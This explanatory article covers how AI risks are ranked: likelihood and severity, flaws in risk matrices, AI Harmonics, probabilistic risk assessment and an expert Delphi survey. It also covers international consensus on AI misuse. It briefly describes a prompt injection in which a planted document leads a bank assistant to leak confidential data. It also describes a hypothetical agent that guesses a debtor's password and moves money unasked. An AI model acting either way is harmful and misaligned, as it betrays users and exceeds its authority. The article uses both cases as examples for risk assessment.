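# How AI risks are ranked, and how countries reach or fail to reach agreement on AI misuse

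## What are risk, adversarial misuse and international consensus?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in many ways, and no government or company has the money or staff to address them all at once. Governments, companies and researchers therefore rank the harms, usually by how likely and how severe each one is. Deliberate misuse is near the top of several of these rankings. Criminals use AI to deceive and steal, hackers use it to break into computers, and many experts fear that it could help someone build a weapon. Much of this misuse crosses borders. For example, a caller in one country can defraud a pensioner in another using software from a third. Governments have tried to agree on common responses, with mixed results. Some of the disagreements are partly about definitions, because "risk", "misuse" and "consensus" each have several meanings in these debates.

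### Harm, severity, likelihood and risk

A fraudster might call a bank customer, using AI to copy her daughter's voice, report an accident and beg for money at once. Because the customer makes the transfer herself, British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

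Harm is damage to people, property, institutions, rights or the environment. The call is a hazard, meaning an event that could cause harm, and the harm begins when the customer loses something. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes nine types of harm and allows one incident to produce several. Here the customer suffers financial and psychological harm, and the bank may suffer reputational harm.

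Severity, or impact, is how bad a harm would be if it happened. UK Finance counted 248,070 authorised push payment fraud cases in the United Kingdom in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), cited in Tennant's *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*. The average loss was about £2,320 a case, which could be a nuisance or a disaster depending on the household. Severity also depends on whether one counts a single case or the total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gave experts a five-level scale on which a "substantial" financial loss starts at $1 million, a "severe" one at $100 million and a "catastrophic" one above $100 billion. A single push payment fraud would hardly register on that scale, but a year of them across the country would be severe.

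Likelihood is the probability that a harm of a given severity occurs within a stated period. Suppose the bank has one million accounts and fraudsters succeed against 2,000 of them in a year. The likelihood for any one account is 0.2% a year, while the likelihood that the bank will see at least one such fraud is close to 100%. Both figures are correct, so a ranking is hard to use if readers can't tell which kind of likelihood it uses. Real counts can also be misread. For example, UK Finance counts defrauded cards or accounts, so its case numbers do not give the number of victims.

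Risk combines the two. Bengio and colleagues define it as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, which leaves open how to combine them. The commonest way is to calculate the expected harm, the sum over all possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its harm:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

At the average British loss of £2,320, the imaginary bank's expected harm is 0.002 × £2,320 = £4.64 per account per year, or £4.64 million across all its accounts. One theft of £4.64 million a year would produce the same total, though the bank and its customers would probably feel very differently about it.

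Phone fraud existed long before voice cloning, so none of this yet isolates AI's contribution. Uplift, the extra ability an attacker gains from AI over what other tools already give, is much harder to measure than losses. Tennant attributes the growth in British fraud largely to AI but gives no share. American figures come closer to isolating it. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the FBI recorded 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, roughly 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to cyber-enabled crime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes that the FBI thinks the figure may be too low. Victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic are unlikely to report that AI was involved. But the figure could also overstate uplift, since some of these scams would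 have succeeded without AI.

### Misuse, malfunction and systemic harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, into three categories. Misuse covers people who deliberately use AI to cause harm, like the fraudster with the cloned voice. Malfunction covers systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways: the bank's own chatbot might give a customer the wrong account number for a mortgage payment. Systemic risks arise from the spread of AI through society and the economy. If cloned voices became so common that customers stopped believing any call from their bank, genuine fraud warnings included, no single call or fault would be to blame. (European Union law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. In that sense it can include misuse.)

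Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, but the two may want opposite things. A fraudster who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safety rules and write scam scripts is misusing it. The chatbot does what he intended, but from the developer's side it has also malfunctioned, because the developer tried to prevent that behaviour.

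Adversarial misuse is the use of an AI system by a person, group or state to harm others on purpose, whatever the reason. Many texts call this "malicious use", but Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) prefer "adversarial use" in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, written for the Paris Peace Forum, a body that brings governments, companies and civil society together. They find the notion of malice too restrictive and intent too difficult to determine. They are right about malice, since a fraudster usually wants money and bears the victim no ill will. Their point about intent is weaker, because they still separate adversarial use from malfunction by its "deliberate harmful purpose", and nobody can establish a purpose without establishing some intent. Their term therefore removes the need to prove a motive but still requires some evidence of intent.

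Espionage is a hard case for that definition. Bengio and colleagues report that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. If an intelligence service used a model to find a way into a foreign ministry's network and copy its files, its officers would describe the work as a public duty, and "malicious" would fit them badly. "Adversarial" would fit, because they intend the ministry to lose its secrets, even if they want only knowledge and don't wish to harm anyone. But the wider word is harder for states to accept, because many of them spy, and a pledge against all adversarial use would cover things the signatories do themselves. Each signatory could read a pledge against "malicious" use as applying only to others.

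AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, create the opposite difficulty. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to recover an overdue payment, and the agent guesses the debtor's password and moves the money. To the debtor, this looks just like cyber theft, but it counts as a malfunction because the owner did not ask for it and the developer did not want it. It would be misuse if the owner had chosen the agent because they knew it behaved this way. If the owner suspected it might and preferred not to ask, the case falls somewhere between the two, and the three categories have no obvious place for recklessness.

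### How the categories shape a ranking

Ranking risks requires a list of them. Saeri and colleagues took theirs from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled from existing lists. It contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The team built it because people often used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which made it harder to coordinate responses.

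One of the repository's two ways of classifying risks is by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system brings the risk about, whether they do so intentionally, and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an AI system can be the one pursuing it. The agent that raided the debtor's account could therefore be classified as an AI acting intentionally, although Bengio and colleagues would classify the same event as a malfunction.

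The other classification sorts risks by subject, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) analysed an earlier version with 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, and the shares below come from that version. The banking examples are illustrations.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of listed risks | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 15% | A lending model rejects one ethnic group more often |
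| Privacy and security | 2 | 12% | A chatbot leaks account details |
| Misinformation | 2 | 4% | An assistant misstates a fee |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | A cloned voice talks a customer into a payment |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | A customer follows an AI adviser without checking |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 6 | 19% | Branch staff lose their jobs |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | A payment agent moves money without instructions |

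These shares measure how much attention each domain gets, not how dangerous it is. A domain's share grows when many authors write about it or divide it more finely. The average framework mentioned only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none mentioned them all, so two organisations working from different lists can disagree about priorities just because one list lacks an item. Abercrombie and colleagues found similar gaps when they compared nine classifications of harm. Those of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft had no type for financial and business harm. Anyone using one of these to rank bank fraud would have to count the stolen money under another heading or leave it out.

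Splitting or merging categories of risk can change their order even when nobody's opinion changes. Bengio and colleagues divide misuse into four topics, and malfunctions and systemic risks into two each. Suppose 100 experts each name the topic that worries them most, and 48 choose a form of misuse, 32 a malfunction and 20 a systemic risk, with the votes spread evenly within each category. Misuse comes first if the votes are counted by category, but the two malfunctions come first if they are counted by topic, because each malfunction gets 16 votes and each form of misuse gets 12.

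When experts score every item separately, as they did for Saeri and colleagues, overlap can instead let one fear raise the scores of two items. The repository has a subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and another for AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence and weapons development. Both were in the experts' top five. Saeri and colleagues concede that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both, although the repository assigns each risk to a single subdomain. The weapons subdomain also combines cyberattacks and biological weapons, which Bengio and colleagues treat as separate topics, so someone who fears ransomware and someone who fears an engineered pandemic score the same item.

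### Scientific consensus, political consensus and law

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among experts on what the evidence shows. Bengio and colleagues describe a high degree of convergence on their core findings, including that current risk management techniques are improving but insufficient, though contributors still differ on how severe the risks may become. Their advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, but this scientific agreement does not commit any government to act. Bengio and colleagues recommend no policies and state in a disclaimer that their work does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

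Political consensus is agreement among governments on a text or an action, such as the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Rice and Lindsey Curtet argue that governments need a robust scientific consensus to guide them towards common priorities. Scientific consensus surely helps, but it can't settle every question governments face. Hardly anyone disputes that cloned voices fool people, for example, but governments would still have to agree on who pursues the callers abroad and who repays the victims, and they can't decide that by experiment. Governments can also agree on a text so vague that they never need to agree on the evidence.

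Many international negotiations follow a consensus rule, under which a text passes only if no participating state formally objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, which requires every state to vote in favour, because a government with doubts can stay silent and then put its reservations on record. Suppose 100 states are drafting a declaration on AI scams, and all but one accept a promise to share suspects' data within a week. A majority vote would keep the promise. Under the consensus rule, the 99 must delete it, soften it until the other state stops objecting, or abandon the declaration. The most reluctant state therefore has great power over the wording, but the finished text has no formal opponent among the participants. The rule does not require agreement from states that did not take part. Rice and Lindsey Curtet cite a United Nations review of seven AI governance initiatives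 outside the UN, which found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

Consensus on a text does not make it law. A government that signs a declaration makes a political promise, and other governments can complain if it breaks that promise but cannot take it to court. A treaty creates legal duties. For example, the Budapest Convention on cybercrime obliges its 76 parties to make computer-related fraud a crime and to help one another investigate it, which matters to victims whose money has been sent abroad. The first binding international treaty on AI itself, the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened for signature in September 2024.

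Signing a treaty usually doesn't bind a state to all of its terms. A signature shows that a government means to join, and it obliges the government not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The full duties begin once the state has ratified the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty has entered into force. The European Commission signed the Framework Convention on behalf of the European Union, but in February 2025, as Rice and Lindsey Curtet point out, the EU's member governments had yet to conclude it and the European Parliament had yet to consent. Ratification still leaves the problem of verification, which means checking whether a party is doing what it promised.

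## How do frameworks combine likelihood and impact, and when does the result mislead?

A risk prioritisation framework is a stated method for deciding which risks get attention and resources first. Many organisations rank AI risks much as they rank fires, floods and bad debts, by scoring each risk's likelihood and impact and combining the scores. The method's known faults matter more for AI because some of the worst harms being ranked have never happened.

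### From a list of risks to a ranking

A bank that wanted to rank its AI risks would start by listing them, perhaps from a catalogue such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, and then choose a time horizon. A failure with a 2% chance of happening in any one year has about an 18% chance of happening at least once over ten years, if the years are independent, so scores from different departments are comparable only if they use the same horizon.

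Staff would next place each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, because they rarely know either figure exactly. They might then combine the two in a risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by both bands and has a rating or colour for each cell. In one common variant, staff number the bands and multiply each risk's two numbers to get a score. The bank would then rank the risks by score and give most of its money and staff time to those at the top.

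The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, gives general guidance for any organisation and any type of risk in *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000. An organisation that follows it sets criteria for judging risks, identifies and analyses the risks, evaluates them against the criteria, treats those that need action, and then monitors and records the results. *What is ISO 31000?*, a vendor's guide to the standard, adds that analysts should consider how sources of risk interact and how well existing controls work. But ISO allows likelihood to be a probability, a frequency or a general description, so two banks could both follow the guidance and rank the same risks differently. Organisations can't be certified for following the standard, because ISO offers it only as good practice. A third edition, now at the committee-draft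 stage, will replace the 2018 text.

In *Framing Risk* (2023), part of its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tells organisations to give the most urgent attention and the most thorough process to the risks they judge highest in a given context of use. It leaves the acceptable level of risk to law, industry norms and the organisation itself. But it says development and deployment should stop safely if severe harms are already occurring, significant harms are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, and should not resume until the risks can be managed. An organisation that followed this rule could not offset a catastrophic risk against a good record on small ones.

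NIST also warns that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or low. This is sensible but hard to apply in a ranking, where every item needs a position. Staff who can't estimate a risk must guess a band, leave the risk out or list it separately, and only listing it separately shows readers that staff couldn't estimate it. NIST is now revising the framework.

### How a score can reverse the order

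If the aim is to reduce total damage, a ranking should put the risks with the greatest expected harm first. For a risk with only one possible loss, expected harm is the probability times the loss, or p × h. Suppose a hypothetical company is comparing two risks. It scores severity from 1 to 5, on a scale like the one Saeri and colleagues gave their experts. Band 1 covers losses under $1 million, band 3 runs from $100 million to $10 billion, and band 5 starts at $100 billion. The company also has five likelihood bands, of which band 1 goes up to 2% and band 4 covers 25–50%.

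| | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 30% (band 4) | $1 billion (band 3) | 4 × 3 = 12 | $0.3 billion |
| Risk B | 1% (band 1) | $200 billion (band 5) | 1 × 5 = 5 | $2 billion |

Risk A scores more than twice as high as risk B, although B's expected loss is nearly seven times as large. Better data would not fix this, because every estimate in the table is exact. The error comes from multiplying the band labels as if they were quantities. B's loss is 200 times A's, but its severity number is less than twice as high, while A is 30 times as likely as B and gets a likelihood number four times as high. Multiplying these numbers therefore shrinks the difference in severity far more than the difference in likelihood.

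Adding the band numbers would roughly track expected harm if every band covered the same multiple, say a factor of ten, because the logarithm of p × h equals the logarithm of p plus the logarithm of h. The company's bands cover different multiples, and adding still puts A ahead, 7 to 6. The company would have to redraw its bands before adding could work.

### Cox's critique and the case for keeping the matrix

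Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) treats reversals of this kind as one of several faults in a tool then popular for risks ranging from highway construction to terrorism. Another is poor resolution. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. In the company's matrix, for example, the cell that holds risk A covers both a 25% chance of losing $100 million and a 50% chance of losing $10 billion. Both score 12, although their expected losses, $25 million and $5 billion, differ by a factor of 200.

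Risk matrices most often rank a smaller risk above a larger one when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that common harms are mild and rare ones are severe. Cox showed that for such risks a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Lists of AI misuse partly fit this pattern, since fraud with cloned voices happens every day and nobody has yet used AI to cause a pandemic.

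Cox also objected that users have to assign a severity band even when the consequences are uncertain, and that they can reasonably disagree about which to choose. For example, a cyberattack might have a nine-in-ten chance of costing $5 million and a one-in-ten chance of spreading and costing $50 billion. On the company's scale, an analyst would choose band 2 for the typical case, band 3 for the average (about $5 billion) and band 4 for the worst case. Cox's last objection was that the categories in a matrix cannot support an efficient allocation of resources to countermeasures.

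Cox worked out how a matrix must be designed for its ranking to agree with a quantitative one, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the result for project managers. Agreement is especially difficult in the cell for rare catastrophes, where many of the most feared AI risks would go. In the company's matrix, that cell covers every risk with a likelihood of up to 2% and a loss above $100 billion. No single rating suits them all, because the cell includes both a one-in-a-million chance of losing $150 billion, with an expected loss of $150,000, and a 2% chance of losing $10 trillion, with an expected loss of $200 billion.

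Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts many of these limits and adds that inexperienced or biased users, or people with an agenda, can produce misleading ratings. Talbot still defends matrices because they keep a workshop on track, give some consistency, present complicated information concisely and start a discussion that may be more useful than the rating itself. In a longer reply to the critics, Talbot argues that they test a poorly defined matrix without the inputs people would actually give it, much as a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose is a poor guide to how patients take it.

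This is a reasonable objection to the 10% figure, since real risks are not random pairs, but it does not explain the reversal of A and B, where the inputs were perfect. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, so there is not much evidence from real use to settle the matter. The benefits Talbot describes come mostly from getting people to discuss risks together, which does not require multiplying scores. A matrix is probably harmless as a way to organise a meeting, but it becomes dangerous when people use its scores to set budgets.

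*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends replacing the bands with fully quantitative assessment, which uses ranges of values and probability distributions to carry the uncertainty through the whole analysis. An analyst of the cyberattack above would record both possible losses and their probabilities instead of choosing a band. This is clearly better for bank fraud, which has years of loss data, but for a harm with no precedent someone has to invent the distribution. One recent proposal for AI responds to this lack of numbers by doing without them, and another builds them up from smaller estimates.

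### AI Harmonics: ranking without numbers

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinal scale, which records only the order of harms, because people can often agree on which of two harms is worse without agreeing on how much worse. Its data come from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents involving AI, algorithms and automation. Between 14 March and 11 April 2024, experts produced 816 annotations of these incidents, using the harm taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues to record the type of actual or potential harm and the group affected.

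The severity in the ranking depends on who was affected. Vei and colleagues put nine groups in order, from artists and content creators (1) through subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups and government to the general public (9). They describe this order as illustrative and let users replace it. For each type of harm they calculate the share of annotations that falls on each group, then draw a curve. Its horizontal axis adds up the shares from the lowest-ranked group to the highest, and its vertical axis rises by 1/M for each of the M groups. The score, AIH, is the area under the curve:

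AIH = ∫₀¹ ℓ(x) dx

In a hypothetical example with three groups, 50% of fraud annotations concern workers (rank 1), 30% users (rank 2) and 20% the general public (rank 3). The curve passes through the points (0, 0), (0.5, ⅓), (0.8, ⅔) and (1, 1), and fraud's score is the area beneath it, 0.083 + 0.150 + 0.167 = 0.40. If election interference had shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, it would score 0.70 and rank higher.

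On the real data, political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73 each, autonomy at 0.53, and financial and business harm at 0.51. To test how far the results depended on their choices, the team randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times, and the ranking of harms hardly changed. When they randomly deleted 80% of the annotations, the highest and lowest categories stayed the same.

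The score is simpler than the integral suggests. It follows from the definition that

AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

where the average rank is that of the groups in the annotations. Political and economic harm scores 0.85 because its average rank is just over 8 out of 9. This creates two difficulties. Vei and colleagues present AIH as a measure of how concentrated harm is, but a harm that falls entirely on the fifth of nine groups scores 0.5, and so does one spread evenly over all nine. They also say that the method does not assume equal distances between ranks, yet an average of ranks does exactly that.

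The choice of order matters more than the stability tests suggest. A few swaps between neighbouring groups leave most of the order intact, whereas completely reversing the nine groups takes 36 swaps. Across all possible orders, the team calculated that political and economic harm could range from 0.13 to 0.86, and financial harm from 0.35 to 0.67. The method is robust to small disagreements about whose suffering counts most, but it can't resolve large ones. Someone who thought harm to workers or artists worse than harm to the general public could get a very different list.

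AI Harmonics also leaves out likelihood. Because it uses shares, ten incidents and ten thousand give the same score if they affect the same groups in the same proportions. It doesn't record how badly anyone was hurt, so in the illustrative order a minor nuisance to the public outranks severe harm to a worker. Its most serious limit for this topic is that it can't score a type of harm with no annotated incidents, however much experts fear it, because there are no shares to calculate. Unlike a matrix, the method can show who has appeared in the records so far, but a government should not use it alone to decide whether to prepare for an AI-assisted biological attack.

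### Probabilistic risk assessment: tracing the path to harm

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have rarely or never happened using probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into a sequence of events and estimates the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the known failure rates of its generators and transformers, but a neural network does not divide into parts like that, so the method is difficult to adapt. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

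Assessors begin with a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (such as internet access) and the areas of life it could affect. For each one, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed fixed. They consider both systems that do something harmful well and systems that do something useful badly. For each threat, they trace the steps from the system to the harm, working either forwards from a capability or backwards from a disaster.

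One of the framework's examples fits a bank well. An assistant answers questions by searching a library of documents, and the library accepts documents from outside. An attacker submits one that contains hidden instructions. When an employee later asks a related question, the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and forwards confidential data to the attacker. To estimate the likelihood, assessors multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the ones before it. With invented figures:

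P(breach) = P(document gets in) × P(assistant obeys, given that it got in) × P(data escape, given that it obeys)

= 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 1 in 200 over the chosen period

Each step's probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. An attacker skilled enough to get a document into the library is probably also good at hiding instructions in it, so an estimate based on the average attacker would make the second probability too low. If testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that figure as partial evidence for that step's probability. They also need to know how often a real attacker could try, because five independent attempts with a 30% chance each have an 83% chance of at least one success.

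The assessors then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of them ten times as wide as the next, and one of six severity bands with thresholds for deaths, financial damage and other harms. A standard table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9, so the process still ends in a risk matrix. But the levels mostly behave like sums of the two band numbers, which suits bands that grow by multiples. The table also gives extra weight to the gravest harms. A globally catastrophic outcome gets level 8 at odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and level 6 even when the odds are close to 1 in 100 million.

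This table ranks the two risks in the earlier example correctly, with Risk A at level 5 and Risk B at level 6 or 7. B's level depends on how one treats a likelihood of exactly 1%, which is on the boundary between two bands. However, the table starts the fourth severity band at $40 billion, which looks like a misprint for $400 billion, because the first three bands and the fifth all equate one death with $10 million. With the higher threshold, B would fall to level 5 or 6 and might only tie with A.

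The method's main advantage over AI Harmonics is that it doesn't require a past incident. Assessors can examine an AI-assisted pandemic step by step and record where they have good evidence and where they are guessing, so a critic can dispute one step instead of the whole scenario. The probabilities are still rough. If all three estimates in the bank example were three times too low, the true probability would be 13.5%, two likelihood bands higher. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible, but argue that for global catastrophes the size of the harm and a plausible path to it matter more than a precise probability. That is a fair reason to investigate a catastrophe but a weak basis for ranking it above another, since an imaginative assessor could describe a plausible path to almost anything.

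Two rules for combining results push the levels upwards. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate, and the summary for each part of the taxonomy shows its highest-scoring scenario. Taking the highest score keeps an average from hiding a single grave danger, but it also gives 50 separate scenarios at level 5 the same summary level as one, even though their expected harms would add up. The framework's spreadsheet was still in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, so the case for the framework rests on its reasoning and on the record of similar methods in other industries. Nobody has yet tested whether it predicts AI harms better than a matrix.

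### What likelihood times impact leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of expected harm would omit things that matter to a decision. For misuse, the most important is that attackers respond to defences. The imaginary bank with a million accounts loses £4.64 million a year to 2,000 successful frauds. Suppose those frauds come from 10,000 calls with cloned voices, and a new system stops 90% of the calls that would have succeeded. The bank might expect to save £4.18 million. But if the fraudsters switch to forged messages that succeed 15% of the time, the same 10,000 attempts produce 1,500 frauds and the bank saves only £1.16 million. Unlike a flood, a fraudster looks for the weakest defence, so the likelihood of each kind of attack depends partly on what the defender does about the others. Assessors can add the substitute attack as another path, provided they think of it. Experts who reviewed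 the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues noted that threat models built on familiar vulnerabilities can miss changes in what attackers are able to do.

Scoring risks one at a time also hides whether they would happen together. If 100 banks each have a 1% chance a year of losing £10 million to a flaw in their AI system, the expected total loss is £10 million a year. If the banks use unrelated systems, the chance that more than five of them lose the money in the same year is below 0.1%. If they all use the same model and share the flaw, there is a 1% chance each year that they all lose the money at once, £1 billion in total. Each bank's own risk register would be the same in both cases. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest modelling linked pathways as a network, but they list correlated failures across several AI systems among the problems that still need better methods.

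Scores that combine likelihood and impact also leave out whether a decision can be reversed. A bank can switch off a faulty chatbot, compensate its customers and learn from the mistake. But when a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, and the developer cannot recall the copies if the model later proves useful to attackers. The two decisions might have the same expected harm when they are made, but only the first can be corrected when new evidence arrives. This is a good reason to demand more certainty before an irreversible step than a score would suggest. NIST's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present partly addresses this, but it is based on severity, and a harm can be permanent without being catastrophic.

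A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Expected harm in pounds gives a loss the same weight whether or not the household can afford it. The harm may also fall outside the organisation that does the ranking. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so a developer whose objectives did not include protecting strangers from fraud could follow the procedure and still give their losses little weight. ISO does recommend involving stakeholders, including anyone a decision affects, and NIST notes that the people harmed are not always users of the system. Neither explains how to weigh their losses against the organisation's own. AI Harmonics at least makes such a choice explicit, though ranking whole groups is a crude way to do it.

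The largest risk is not always the best place to spend money. Suppose $50 million would reduce the likelihood of risk A from 30% to 15%, while the same sum spent on risk B would reduce its likelihood only from 1% to 0.99%. Spending on A would prevent $150 million of expected loss, and spending on B would prevent $20 million. A company with only $50 million should therefore spend it on A, even though B is the larger risk. The matrix also put A first, but because it wrongly rated A as the larger risk.

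## Which AI risks do experts rank highest?

Ranking harms that have never happened by likelihood and severity has to rely on someone's judgement. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues collected the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. The experts put AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, near the top on every measure. The order of the other risks changes a good deal depending on which question the experts were answering.

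### How the Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey over several rounds, see their peers' anonymous answers, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group, and the extra rounds let people correct misunderstandings. Saeri and colleagues ran the first round in September 2025. In October and November, they showed participants charts of the group's answers, along with other experts' written reasons, and let them change their scores. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

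To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. They scored only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. An expert who gave 20 points to the most severe level thought it had a 20% chance. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumed that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

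The scale described each level for ten areas of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
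| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told the experts to use the highest level that applied if several types of harm were possible. A risk could therefore be rated catastrophic without killing anyone, for example by producing a total surveillance state.

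### What the experts estimated

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic.

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
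| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation is a separate risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual.

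The intervals show how much each average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They overlap so much that another sample could easily rank the top four differently. They don't measure how wrong such experts might be as a group.

An average can also hide disagreement among experts. In a hypothetical survey where 80 of 100 experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 20 gave it 85%, the average would be 21%, a figure none of them gave. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most sharply about the catastrophic level, especially for dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and other risks with no historical record. Three rounds of discussion did not remove that disagreement.

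The experts expected every risk to be less severe with pragmatic mitigations, but they still gave five risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance was 12% for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 risks had a chance below 5%. However, the experts may have had very different policies in mind, such as voluntary testing or a licensing law, because Saeri and colleagues described the scenario only briefly.

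The experts also rated AI users and members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. Among industries, they considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard, because a developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the disadvantage itself while most of the benefit goes to other people.

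Some experts rejected this division of responsibility. One, writing about fraud, rated governance bodies "minimally responsible", arguing that a judge is not responsible for crimes in the way that a criminal or a maker of lock picks is. The disagreement is partly about the word "responsible", which the study used to cover obligation, capability and causal influence. A government may, for example, have a strong duty to prevent fraud even if it has not caused any.

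### How the order depends on the measure

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance.

| | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk C | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Risk D | 15% | 30% | 45% | 10% | 3.5 |

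Risk C is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe but also more likely to cause only minor harm. These differences cancel out in mean severity only because the average treats every step on the scale as equal. In money, the step from severe to catastrophic is at least $90 billion, while the step from minor to substantial can be a few dollars. Mean severity therefore has the same fault as a risk matrix that multiplies band numbers, and the chance of catastrophe is a better guide for anyone mainly worried about disasters.

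Which risks make the top five depends on whether they are ranked by chance of catastrophe or by mean severity. Under business as usual, AI misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals or values, had roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. But false information made the top five on mean severity, while misalignment did not.

The ranking also depends on the assumption about mitigations. With reasonable efforts from everyone, the figure for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points to 7%, while environmental harm stayed at 12%, level with weapons and cyberattacks. A government that expected such efforts could rank environmental harm joint first, although only 34 experts rated it. Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether the risks that fell most are easier to reduce or simply started higher.

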